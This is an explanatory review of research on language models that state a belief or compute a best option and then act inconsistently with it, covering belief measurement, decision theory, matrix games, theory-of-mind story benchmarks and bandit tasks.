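# Why language models may disregard or revise their own earlier beliefs when they act

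## What counts as a belief, a stated reason and an action in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it to predict the next word across a vast body of writing, then adjust it using human ratings and tasks whose answers a machine can check. The trained model answers questions, plays games, gives medical advice and operates other software. Experiments since 2023 have shown that a model can work something out correctly, state it, and then choose an action that would make sense only if the statement were false, although users tend to assume that a model will act on its conclusions. Researchers have found this in games, repeated choices, bets, medical decisions, navigation and real computer tasks.

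A researcher who calls any of these cases a failure has to know what the model took to be true, how confident it was, and which action would have been best given both. Much of the disagreement about the cases comes from differences in how researchers measured these things.

### How an earlier conclusion reaches a later choice

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model processes them. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model uses the last layer's numbers for the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to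 the text and runs the computation again.

A language model has no separate store for its conclusions. Suppose a model writes on line 3 that rain is likely and on line 30 chooses whether to take an umbrella. Line 3 can affect that choice only because its words are still in the context (the text the model is working from) and because attention can reach the internal activity the model computed from them. A new conversation contains neither the words nor that activity. Even when both are available, the model's choice need not depend on the earlier conclusion.

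Written text matters most when a problem needs many steps in a row. One run through the layers has a fixed depth, however long the input, so a long calculation has to pass through text that the model writes and then reads back. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, proved that on such serial tasks, replacing the written reasoning with anything that does not depend on its content limits a model to the accuracy that a shallow computation could reach without it. When they erased the reasoning of open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82. Their proof does not require the reasoning to be readable or to state the real reasons for the answer. It also does not apply to easy choices, such as whether to take an umbrella, which need so little serial work that the sentences before the decision may contribute nothing to it.

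*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as a working memory that is also an incomplete record, because some of the reasoning that matters may never appear in it. A stated reason is a passage of this text given as the basis for a choice. An action is also text, such as a move in a game, the letter of an option, or a tool call, which is a formatted line that other software carries out. The model produces belief reports, stated reasons and actions through the same token-by-token process, which does not guarantee that they agree.

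### Measuring a belief

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) starts from the idea that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective in a way that other representations need not be. Herrmann and Levinstein treat an internal representation as belief-like only if it is accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent under logic and rephrasing, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces its output. A weaker definition is enough for the experiments, where a belief is what a model treats as true or probable, as estimated by a named measurement. The word implies nothing about consciousness. An inferred belief is one the model worked out itself earlier in the exchange. A given belief has the same content, but the prompt supplies it as a fact.

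The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask for it. The answer, such as "70% chance of rain", is a stated belief. Asking works with any model, including those whose internals a company keeps closed, but the wording of the question can change the answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between formats were only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed in 26.8%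 of the cases where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about the same case, across kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. For the most capable models it could, and a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. A stated probability was much less predictive for weak models. This partly reconciles the two studies, since the Qwen models had at most 7 billion parameters. A finding about stated belief in a small or old model may therefore not carry over to a current one.

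A researcher with more access can instead read the probability that the model assigns to an answer token, such as "yes". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that these probabilities are well calibrated for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, but that most deployed models do not expose them. They also measure only how likely a particular word is to come next. If the model has just written an argument ending in "so it will rain", the next "yes" may get a probability near 1 regardless of any earlier doubts.

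Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. Each extra sample takes more computation. Because different sentences can have the same meaning, researchers usually group the samples by meaning before counting, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Agreement among samples is an imperfect measure of degree of belief, because a model that assigns rain a 70% probability could reasonably answer "rain" ten times out of ten. These methods also have no settled ranking. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites some studies in which stated confidence does better than sampling and others in which it does worse, and shows that the result can depend on how the methods are compared, even when the answers stay the same.

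The last method uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity. What the probe recovers is an internal belief. A probe can pick up something other than the fact it was meant to read. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a published probe for truth and found that its accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before a model began to answer a question, whether its sampled answers would disagree with one another. In 9 of 11 sets of factual questions, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question. Even a probe that reads the right fact shows only that the information is present. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have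 to change the internal activity and observe the behaviour, a technique known as steering.

### One conversation or two

A researcher can ask a model for a belief and an action in the same conversation or in separate ones, and the two designs test different things. In a single conversation, the stated belief is in the context when the model chooses, so a choice that contradicts it shows that the model did not act on a conclusion it had available. But asking for the belief may itself change the choice, since a model that has just written "70%" can act on a number it might not otherwise have produced. Economists face the same problem with human subjects. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by eliciting beliefs and actions in separate contexts.

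When the belief report and the action come from separate conversations, a mismatch cannot show that the model ignored its own words, because the report was not in the conversation where it acted. The mismatch may not show incoherence either. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then drew several probability reports from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the reports for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model can therefore reach different beliefs in two conversations about the same patient and act sensibly on each.

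Text that accumulates between two measurements of a belief can also change the result. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured stances on moral, safety and political questions before and after long exchanges, both by asking the model and by observing which action or tool it chose. After a debate, GPT-5 had shifted 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its behaviour. After researching a political topic, it had shifted 1.7% of its stated positions and 9.9% of its behaviour. A belief reported at the start of a long session is therefore weak evidence of what the model treats as true at the end.

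### The best action under a belief

The standard test of whether an action fits a belief comes from decision theory. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts it, the rule is to choose the act for which that average is highest. In symbols:

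a* = argmax over a of Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the believed probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the value of taking action a in that state. "Argmax" means the action that makes the sum largest, so a* is the best response to the belief.

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7. Carrying an umbrella has a loss of 1 in any weather, getting wet has a loss of 5, and a dry walk without an umbrella has a loss of 0. The expected loss is 1 for carrying the umbrella and 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5 for leaving it behind, so the best response is to carry it. A model that reports 0.7 and leaves the umbrella behind shows a belief-action gap, which here adds 2.5 to the expected loss.

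Carrying the umbrella and leaving it have the same expected cost when the probability of rain is 0.2. A model whose belief fell from 0.7 to 0.3 should still carry the umbrella, so its actions reveal a change of belief only when the change crosses 0.2. The better choice also depends on the costs. If getting wet cost 1.2, leaving the umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.7 would have an expected cost of 0.84 and would be the better choice, even though the order of preference among the outcomes is the same as before. If an experiment leaves the payoffs vague, one could therefore object that the model was weighing something else.

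Whether a model acts on its stated values is a separate question from whether it acts on its stated beliefs, because values enter the rule through u and beliefs through P. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) found widespread mismatches between what models say and what they choose. For example, a model that praises thrift but chooses the expensive option could still be acting on every probability it reports.

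### Accuracy, calibration, consistency and faithfulness

The umbrella case also illustrates four properties that are easy to confuse. The first is accuracy, which is how well the belief matches the world. A 0.7 forecast of rain is more accurate than a 0.4 forecast if it rains, and less accurate if it stays dry.

Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts. A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as the probabilities it reports, so that it rains on about 70% of the days for which it reports 0.7. A model can be calibrated and still know very little. Where it rains on three days in ten, a model that reports 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement was about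 twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A model acts consistently when its action fits its own belief, whether or not that belief is accurate. For example, a model that wrongly reports a 0.7 chance of rain during a drought and takes an umbrella is consistent. If it reports 0.7 and leaves the umbrella behind, it is inconsistent, even if the day turns out dry.

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose a model writes "rain is likely, so I will take the umbrella", and a researcher then changes the forecast to a 5% chance of rain and runs the case again. If the model still takes the umbrella, the forecast probably didn't produce the first choice, even though that choice was consistent and the explanation sensible. Reasoning can also be faithful when the choice is poor. A model may write that it is ignoring the forecast because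 umbrellas are a nuisance, and that may be what drove its choice.

### Overlooking a belief and revising it

When a model infers a 0.7 chance of rain and then leaves the umbrella behind, it may have either overlooked its belief or revised it. An overlooked belief stays at 0.7 but plays no part in the choice. A revised belief is replaced before the choice, perhaps when the model writes that the sky will clear and the chance of rain is more like 0.1. Leaving the umbrella is the best response to that revised belief. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported both errors in a matrix game in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*

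The final choice alone doesn't show whether a model revised its earlier belief or disregarded it. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) built a test to distinguish the two. For each of 200 cases, they asked for a probability in a fresh context five times and averaged the answers. In another context, they gave the same evidence, added how bad each kind of mistake would be, and asked for a probability and an action together. The difference between the first probability and the second, after allowing for random variation between repeated answers, measures revision. The share of actions that contradict the second probability measures how often the model fails to act on a belief it states in the same response.

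When six small models, none larger than 12 billion parameters, gave a short answer without reasoning, they contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of decisions. Their probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond the scatter once costs appeared. Writing out the reasoning first cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but probabilities still moved by 0.10 or more.

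That shift is unreasonable because how bad it would be to get wet has no bearing on whether it will rain. Revision is reasonable when new evidence arrives or when the model finds an error in its earlier work. Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should move a belief. Suppose the model, still at 0.7, learns that the barometer is rising, which happens on 20% of rainy days and 80% of dry ones. The probability of rain falls to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37. This revision is sound, but the model should still take the umbrella because 0.37 is above the break-even point of 0.2. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry et al., 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when updating in context, though reasoning and the ability to run code drastically improved the results.

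*BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for long-running assistants, draws the line at outside evidence and classes a shift without it as drift. That is too strict for a model that reasons at length, since rechecking a sum can properly overturn a conclusion when no new fact has come in. A statistical test avoids having to decide what counts as evidence. If updates are reasonable, the starting belief should not predict which way they will go:

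E[change in belief | starting belief] = 0

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this condition to forecasting, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers. A second model scored the belief at the start and end of each piece of reasoning. In most settings, the starting belief predicted the change, with high beliefs tending to rise and low ones to fall. Where the true answers were known, more entrenched reasoning was also less accurate. The test works only on a large set of cases, because a single move from 0.7 to 0.8 could be entrenchment or a good inference, and a researcher would have to read the evidence and the reasoning to tell which.

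## Correct predictions that the next answer does not use: a matrix game and short stories

In December 2023, Fan and colleagues asked whether language models could stand in for people in economics experiments. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now long out of date. In one experiment, GPT-4 predicted another player's move correctly almost every time, but then chose the wrong reply in about a third of the trials.

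### A game with one sensible prediction

Fan and colleagues' experiment uses a simplified, two-player version of the ring-network game, which the economist Kneeland published in 2015. In a ring, each player's payoff depends on a neighbour's move, so a player has to predict that move before choosing. In the two-player version, the opponent chooses X or Y, and the player chooses U or V.

The payoffs here are illustrative, with the same structure as those in the experiment. The opponent gets 10 points from Y and 5 from X, whatever the player does. The player's points depend on both moves:

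| | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays U | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Player plays V | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An opponent who wants points will choose Y. Against Y, the player earns 10 from V and only 5 from U, so V is the best response. A player who ignores the opponent's payoffs and treats X and Y as equally likely will prefer U.

The model played the game under three conditions. In the implicit-belief condition, the researchers showed it all the payoffs and asked for its move. In the explicit-belief condition, they first asked it what the opponent would do and then, in the same conversation, asked for its move. In the given-belief condition, they told it what the opponent would do and asked only for its move.

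The opponent's payoffs never changed, but the researchers used four sets of payoffs for the player. In two sets, U and V had equal average payoffs. In the other two, as in the example, the wrong move had the higher average. Each model played each set 20 times per condition. The models were biased towards particular letters (GPT-3 towards U), so the researchers swapped the payoffs of U and V in half of the trials.

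The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Where a cell has two figures, each belongs to one set of payoffs.

| Model and condition | Predicted the opponent | Best move, equal averages | Best move, average favours the wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, implicit belief | – | 50, 40 | 10, 10 |
| GPT-3.5, explicit belief | 95–100 | 60, 65 | 25, 35 |
| GPT-3.5, given belief | – | 85, 95 | 90, 80 |
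| GPT-4, implicit belief | – | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| GPT-4, explicit belief | 95–100 | 75, 60 | 65, 75 |
| GPT-4, given belief | – | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

In its 80 explicit-belief trials, GPT-4 predicted the opponent's move correctly 79 times but chose the best move 55 times, so at least 24 of its 25 wrong moves followed a correct prediction. GPT-3.5 predicted correctly 77 times and chose the best move 37 times. When given the belief, GPT-4 chose the best move all 80 times and GPT-3.5 did so 70 times. GPT-3 did poorly in every condition.

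Asking for the prediction helped. Without it, GPT-4 found the best move in only 2 of 80 trials, far worse than tossing a coin. Comparing averages cannot fully explain this result, because the averages were equal in half of those trials. GPT-4 evidently used the inferred belief in some trials of the explicit-belief condition, but it is unclear why it did not in 25 of them.

The models probably understood the aim. When the researchers told them to favour their own income and offered two ways of splitting a sum of money, all three models chose correctly every time.

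### Two errors that lead to the same move

Fan and colleagues read the transcripts of the failures and found two errors. They write the correct calculation as p(aₘ | aₒ, M), meaning that the player's move, aₘ, depends on the opponent's predicted move, aₒ, and the payoffs, M.

When a model overlooks its belief, it calculates p(aₘ | M), without aₒ. In the example, it compares the averages of 12.5 and 5 and picks U, although its own prediction of Y is still in the conversation. When a model revises its belief, it replaces aₒ with a different prediction. It decides that the opponent might choose X after all, compares 20 with 0, and again picks U. Its arithmetic is correct, but it had no reason to revise its prediction, because nothing about the opponent has changed.

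It was mostly GPT-3.5 that overlooked its earlier beliefs, while GPT-4 more often revised them. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-3.5 made a similar error one step earlier, when forming a belief about its opponent. It described the opponent's moves as a repeating loop but still concluded that the opponent had no particular pattern.

The researchers think that the payoffs confused the models that overlooked their beliefs, and that the models that revised their beliefs lacked confidence in them. Some numerical results support the first explanation. GPT-3.5 chose the best move in 25 of 40 trials when the average payoffs were equal and in 12 of 40 when the average favoured the wrong move, which would be expected if it was comparing averages. The researchers based the second explanation on their reading of what the models wrote, since the experiment did not measure confidence.

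The payoffs allow a rough test of whether the model was merely unsure of its prediction. Let q be the probability that the player gives to X. In the example, U is worth 20q + 5(1 − q) points and V is worth 10(1 − q), so the two are equal at q = 0.2. A player who predicts Y but is only 75% sure should therefore choose U. When U and V have equal averages, the break-even point is always q = 0.5, so V is the better move for anyone who thinks Y is more likely than X. A model that was merely unsure should do well in the equal-average trials and badly in the others.

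GPT-4 did about equally well in both kinds of trial, with 27 of 40 and 28 of 40, so mild doubt is a poor explanation of its errors. When it erred in the equal-average trials, it must either have come to think X was more likely or have chosen for a reason unrelated to its prediction. GPT-3.5 did worse when the average favoured U. This would happen whether it ignored its prediction or mildly doubted it, which weakens the evidence that it was overlooking its belief.

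The written doubts may not have caused the choices either, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues later built a test to distinguish revising an earlier belief from disregarding it, which would provide firmer evidence.

### Handing the belief back to the model

As a remedy, Fan and colleagues suggest presenting a model's inferred belief back to it as a given belief. Their experiment tested this only in part, because the researchers supplied the given belief and it was always correct. A system that fed a model its own predictions would also present the wrong ones as given. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) that putting a probe's reading of the model's internal belief into the prompt did not consistently improve play.

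It is also unclear why the given belief worked so well, because the condition changed more than the source of the belief. Telling a model that the opponent will choose Y sets q to 0, whereas a model that has reasoned its way to Y may still have a q of 0.3. The given-belief conversation also leaves out the model's own analysis of the opponent, which may have distracted it. Useful controls would be to repeat the model's own sentence word for word in the user's turn, and to supply a false prediction and see whether the model follows it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is rather rough and needs more comparisons of this kind.

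Another common objection is that there were too few trials, which affects some findings more than others. Twelve correct moves out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 36% to 81%, so the differences among GPT-4's four explicit-belief scores could easily be chance. The difference between 55 and 80 correct moves out of 80 is much too large to be chance. The experiment shows that GPT-4 often failed to use a correct prediction in this game, but it covered only one opponent, one kind of game and models from 2023, so it cannot show how common the failure is elsewhere.

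### Stories about what people do not know

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test that uses 1,147 two-sentence stories. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and only those that all three human annotators judged valid in every respect were kept. In each story, a person is unaware of something important. For example, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier.

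The model answers three questions about each story:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware that the crisps are mouldy? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The first question asks about awareness, the second asks about behaviour, and the third asks for a judgement. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so the model has to infer that Mary cannot see through the can. The "ToM" in the title stands for theory of mind, which is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others know or want.

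The 2026 version of the paper covers 21 models. Guessing would score 50% on each question. GPT-4o scored 95.6% on awareness, 49.5% on behaviour and 15.3% on judgement. GPT-5 scored higher on all three, with 98.5%, 64.4% and 40.0%, but it also did best on awareness and worst on judgement. The highest score on behaviour was 84.1%, from OpenAI's o1-preview, and the highest on judgement was 65.8%, from DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

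These stories differ from the matrix game in two ways. The second answer is a prediction about somebody else, with no payoffs for the model, so a wrong answer shows poor inference but not necessarily a poor choice of action. The basic version of the test also asks the three questions in separate prompts, so when GPT-5 predicts that Mary will report the mould, its correct answer about her awareness is not in the context. This resembles the implicit-belief condition, in which the model had to come up with the useful intermediate step unprompted.

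To get closer to the explicit-belief condition, Gu and colleagues added a reminder. They placed the awareness question and the model's own answer to it before the next question. The percentages of correct answers changed as follows:

| Model | Behaviour | Behaviour with reminder | Judgement | Judgement with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.0 | 90.1 | 19.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
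| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |

With the reminder, all four models used their belief about Mary's awareness in most of the behaviour questions. The remaining errors most resemble GPT-4's 25 wrong moves, because the prompt usually contained the model's own correct answer. Llama-3.1-405B answered the awareness question correctly 97.8% of the time but, even with that answer in the prompt, misjudged about three quarters of the actions.

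A reminder can only repeat what the model already believes, even if that belief is wrong. GPT-3.5 answered 36.5% of the awareness questions correctly, and reminding it of its answers raised its behaviour score from 7.6% to only 12.2%. The same limit would apply to any method that takes beliefs a model has inferred and presents them to it as given.

A general instruction to think step by step helped much less than the reminder. It raised GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5% to 62.8% and slightly lowered Llama-3.1-405B's. In one of the stories, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden in it, and the question is whether a neighbour will offer to help or keep a safe distance. GPT-4o wrote out several steps of reasoning and chose the safe distance. It wrote that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would put safety first, but did not explain how the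 neighbour could know. A more specific instruction, to think carefully about what each person is and is not aware of, raised GPT-4o's scores to 87.4% on behaviour and 86.7% on judgement.

### Missing ability or unused ability

A model that correctly identifies Mary as unaware of the mould may still predict that she will report it. The model may be unable to connect her unawareness to her behaviour, or it may be able to but do so only when something in the prompt calls for it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tests these two explanations on three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

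Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, showed the largest difference between awareness and behaviour, scoring 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour in the same stories. When reminded of its own awareness answer, it scored 63.2% on behaviour. The model could produce everything in the reminder itself, so the increase of 34 percentage points is evidence of unused ability.

The rise in score after the reminder is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions have only two options. The initial score of 28.9% is well below chance, so the model was systematically choosing what an informed person would do. If the reminder had only removed that tendency and left the model guessing, the score would have risen to 50%. Only the 13 points above 50% require a connection between awareness and behaviour.

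The person in every story is unaware, so the correct answer is always "no" to the awareness question and "reasonable" to the judgement question. A model that always answered "no" would get a perfect awareness score without understanding the stories, and a model that usually called actions unreasonable would score close to zero on judgement. Saxena and colleagues found a pattern like this in GPT-oss-20B, which scored 100% on awareness and 3.1% on judgement.

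Gu and colleagues defend the design by arguing that when a character knows the truth, a model's correct prediction could come from the character's belief or from the facts. This is a good reason to concentrate on unaware characters, but some stories with informed characters would have shown whether the models were giving a fixed answer. Rewording the judgement question did not remove the problem, since three large models stayed at or below 30% on every version.

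Two other results from Saxena and colleagues fit better with the models lacking an ability than with their failing to use what they know. When Llama-3.1-8B was shown a behaviour question from a similar story with its correct answer, its behaviour score rose to 66.0%, but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model that had started to use what it knew about Mary should have improved on both. The researchers also tested models on a benchmark of longer stories, in which people's beliefs and feelings change over five scenes and each question has seven or eight options. Giving the models a table of the correct mental states for every scene raised overall accuracy only from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These small gains fit with the models being unable to work out the answer even when they are given the correct beliefs.

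The scoring method also matters. Saxena and colleagues took as the model's answer whichever option's text it found more probable. The models wrote no reasoning in the basic test, and none in the step-by-step condition either, because the options were scored directly after the instruction to reason. The method also tends to favour shorter options, because it adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens. Gu and colleagues had obtained quite different scores for Llama-3.1-8B, with 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. With a reminder, however, its behaviour score was about 60% in both studies.

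For the larger models, unused ability is the better explanation. When Gu and colleagues combined the reminder with the instruction to consider what each person is aware of, GPT-4o scored 93.5% on behaviour and 94.7% on judgement, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.9% and 96.5%. Neither the reminder nor the instruction added new facts about the story. The question is still open for small models, as Saxena and colleagues acknowledge.

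### Newer models in games

GPT-5, the newest model in the published story results, was released in August 2025 and is several releases behind the current models. Researchers have tested more recent models in games, with mixed results.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had GPT-5.4 play hide-and-seek, in which two players each choose one of two places. The seeker wins if the choices match; otherwise the hider wins. The opponent was a program that continually estimated what the model would do next, so the researchers knew exactly what the opponent believed. In 54 decisions from recorded games, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it used its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers gave it the correct belief.

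These figures are very close to GPT-4's 69% and 100% in the matrix game, but the cause is different. GPT-4's predictions were already correct, whereas GPT-5.4 improved because a right belief replaced a wrong one. Its own estimates were poor, and in a larger set of games they were less accurate than guessing the same number every time. Xie and colleagues also ran a control that the 2023 experiment lacked. When they gave GPT-5.4 beliefs shuffled from other decisions, it did worse than with the correct ones, which shows that it was using the content of the beliefs.

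Other recent models have acted on their predictions almost perfectly. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 in four games, including a five-player ring game inspired by Kneeland's. Each player in the ring picks a number from 1 to 20 and earns that many points. A player earns 10 extra points for picking exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number, and 3 extra points for picking exactly 7 above the right neighbour's number. Naive players all pick 20, so the best reply to them is 17, the best reply to players who pick 17 is 14, and so on.

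The prompt described how many steps ahead the other players were thinking. A separate model read the player's written reasoning, without seeing its choice, and extracted the moves it expected from the others. The player's choice was nearly always the best response to those expected moves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made exactly the right move in the ring in only 41.1% of trials, but was within one step of it in 97.8%. It tended to stop reasoning one step too early and then respond correctly to its own wrong prediction. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* had found the reverse in GPT-4, which predicted correctly but then responded wrongly.

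Zhang and Sarkar did find one mismatch between what the models predicted and what they played, when the models had to infer the opponent's strategy from 30 past moves. In this game, a player picks a number from 50 to 70 and earns that many points, plus 24 if the number is 2 below the opponent's or 8 if it is 1 below. The models correctly worked out that their opponent usually played 52. The best reply to 52 is 50, which earns 74 points, yet in 64 of 80 trials they played 70.

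The payoffs suggest that playing 70 was close to the best choice, even though it looks like overlooking a belief. Playing 70 earns 70 points for certain. Playing 50 earns more only if the opponent plays 52 at least 83% of the time. The formula that Zhang and Sarkar used to generate the past moves includes some randomness, so this opponent plays 52 only about 76% of the time, and playing 50 would earn about 68 points on average. By the same calculation, 52 is the better reply to an opponent who usually plays 54, and the models did tend to choose it. A researcher who records only the most likely prediction can therefore mistake a sensible response to uncertainty for a failure to use a belief.

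The models' play against a naive opponent is harder to justify. They correctly identified the opponent as naive but then chose a number several steps too low, as if they were playing an opponent that reasoned much more deeply.

These comparisons also need a baseline, because a random move will sometimes be the best response by luck. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) calculates this baseline for several card and dice games. A random move agrees with the stated belief half of the time in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, and 12% of the time in Liar's Dice. In situations where the models' moves depended on the state of the game, agreement was 19 percentage points above the baseline for a Qwen model, 17 points above it for a Mistral model and 4 points below it for an OLMo model. GPT-4's 69% in the matrix game was also only 19 points above chance.

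## Working out the best option and picking another in repeated choices

In the matrix game, the player knows every payoff in advance. In many repeated choices, the player learns about an option's payoff only by choosing it. The standard version is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The player chooses among several arms, each of which pays a random reward around a fixed but unknown average, and tries to earn as much as possible in a limited number of pulls. Pulling the arm that has paid best so far usually earns a good reward now, while pulling an unfamiliar arm may reveal a better one for later.

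### A bonus for rarely tried options

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is a common way to balance the two aims. The player gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of pulls so far, n is the number of those pulls that went to that arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player pulls that arm more often.

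Suppose that after 20 pulls, arm A has averaged a reward of 0.6 over 15 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.5 over 5. Arm A gets a bonus of 0.63, for a score of about 1.23, and arm B gets a bonus of 1.09, for a score of about 1.59. The player should therefore pull B, although A has the higher average. If the player has never pulled an arm, n is 0 and the bonus is infinite, so a player who follows the rule tries every arm once before repeating any.

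### Infinite scores and familiar buttons

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which tests models on six games, described a "knowing-doing gap". In the dungeon game NetHack, GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly called rotten food very dangerous when asked. NetHack is too complicated to calculate the right move at every turn, so the gap was hard to measure. It is easier to measure in a bandit, where a few lines of code can calculate every option's upper confidence bound (UCB) score.

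In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026, first released in April 2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues used a bandit task to measure the gap between working out the best option and choosing it. They tested Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. The bandit's arms were coloured buttons, and the researchers prompted the model to write down the UCB (upper confidence bound) rule, calculate each button's score and choose accordingly. The model played 64 games of 50 presses each, for a total of 3,200 decisions.

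To measure "knowing", the researchers extracted the scores from the model's written reasoning and calculated the true scores. They counted the reasoning as correct if the same button had the highest score in both, so small arithmetic errors did not matter. To measure "doing", they classified the button the model pressed as optimal if it had the highest true score, greedy if it had the highest score only among the buttons already tried, and "other" otherwise. The table gives percentages of all decisions.

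| | Greedy | Optimal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The top row adds up to about 90%, but the paper reports the share of correct reasoning as 87% in its main text and 89% in its appendix. After correct reasoning, the model made the greedy choice about 64% of the time and the optimal choice about 24% of the time.

By these definitions, a greedy choice is possible only while at least one button is untried. Once the player has tried them all, the best tried button is also the best overall, so pressing it counts as optimal. In every decision counted in the 58.1%, therefore, the model gave its top score to an untried button and then pressed one it had already tried.

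In one example, the model had pressed blue 4 times and green 7 times, and had not tried the other buttons. It scored blue at 1.17, green at 1.47 and the others at infinity, adding "We'll explore these later". Then it wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. The scores for blue and green should have been about 1.58 and 1.62, but the untried buttons would still have scored highest.

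The 3,200 decisions are also far from independent, because a model that never tries the purple button can make the same mistake on forty presses in a row. The 64% is best understood as a measure of how long the model stayed stuck, and a few early failures to explore could account for much of it.

### Greediness and copying

Schmied and colleagues describe two habits that lead models to choose badly in bandit games. The first is greediness, or settling too early on the best option among the few already tried. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model tried 40% of the buttons on average when it reasoned in writing, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten presses, and doubling the length of the game did not make them start again. Llama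 3 and Qwen 2.5 models behaved similarly. The largest Gemma model tried almost 90% of the buttons when they were labelled with numbers instead of colours.

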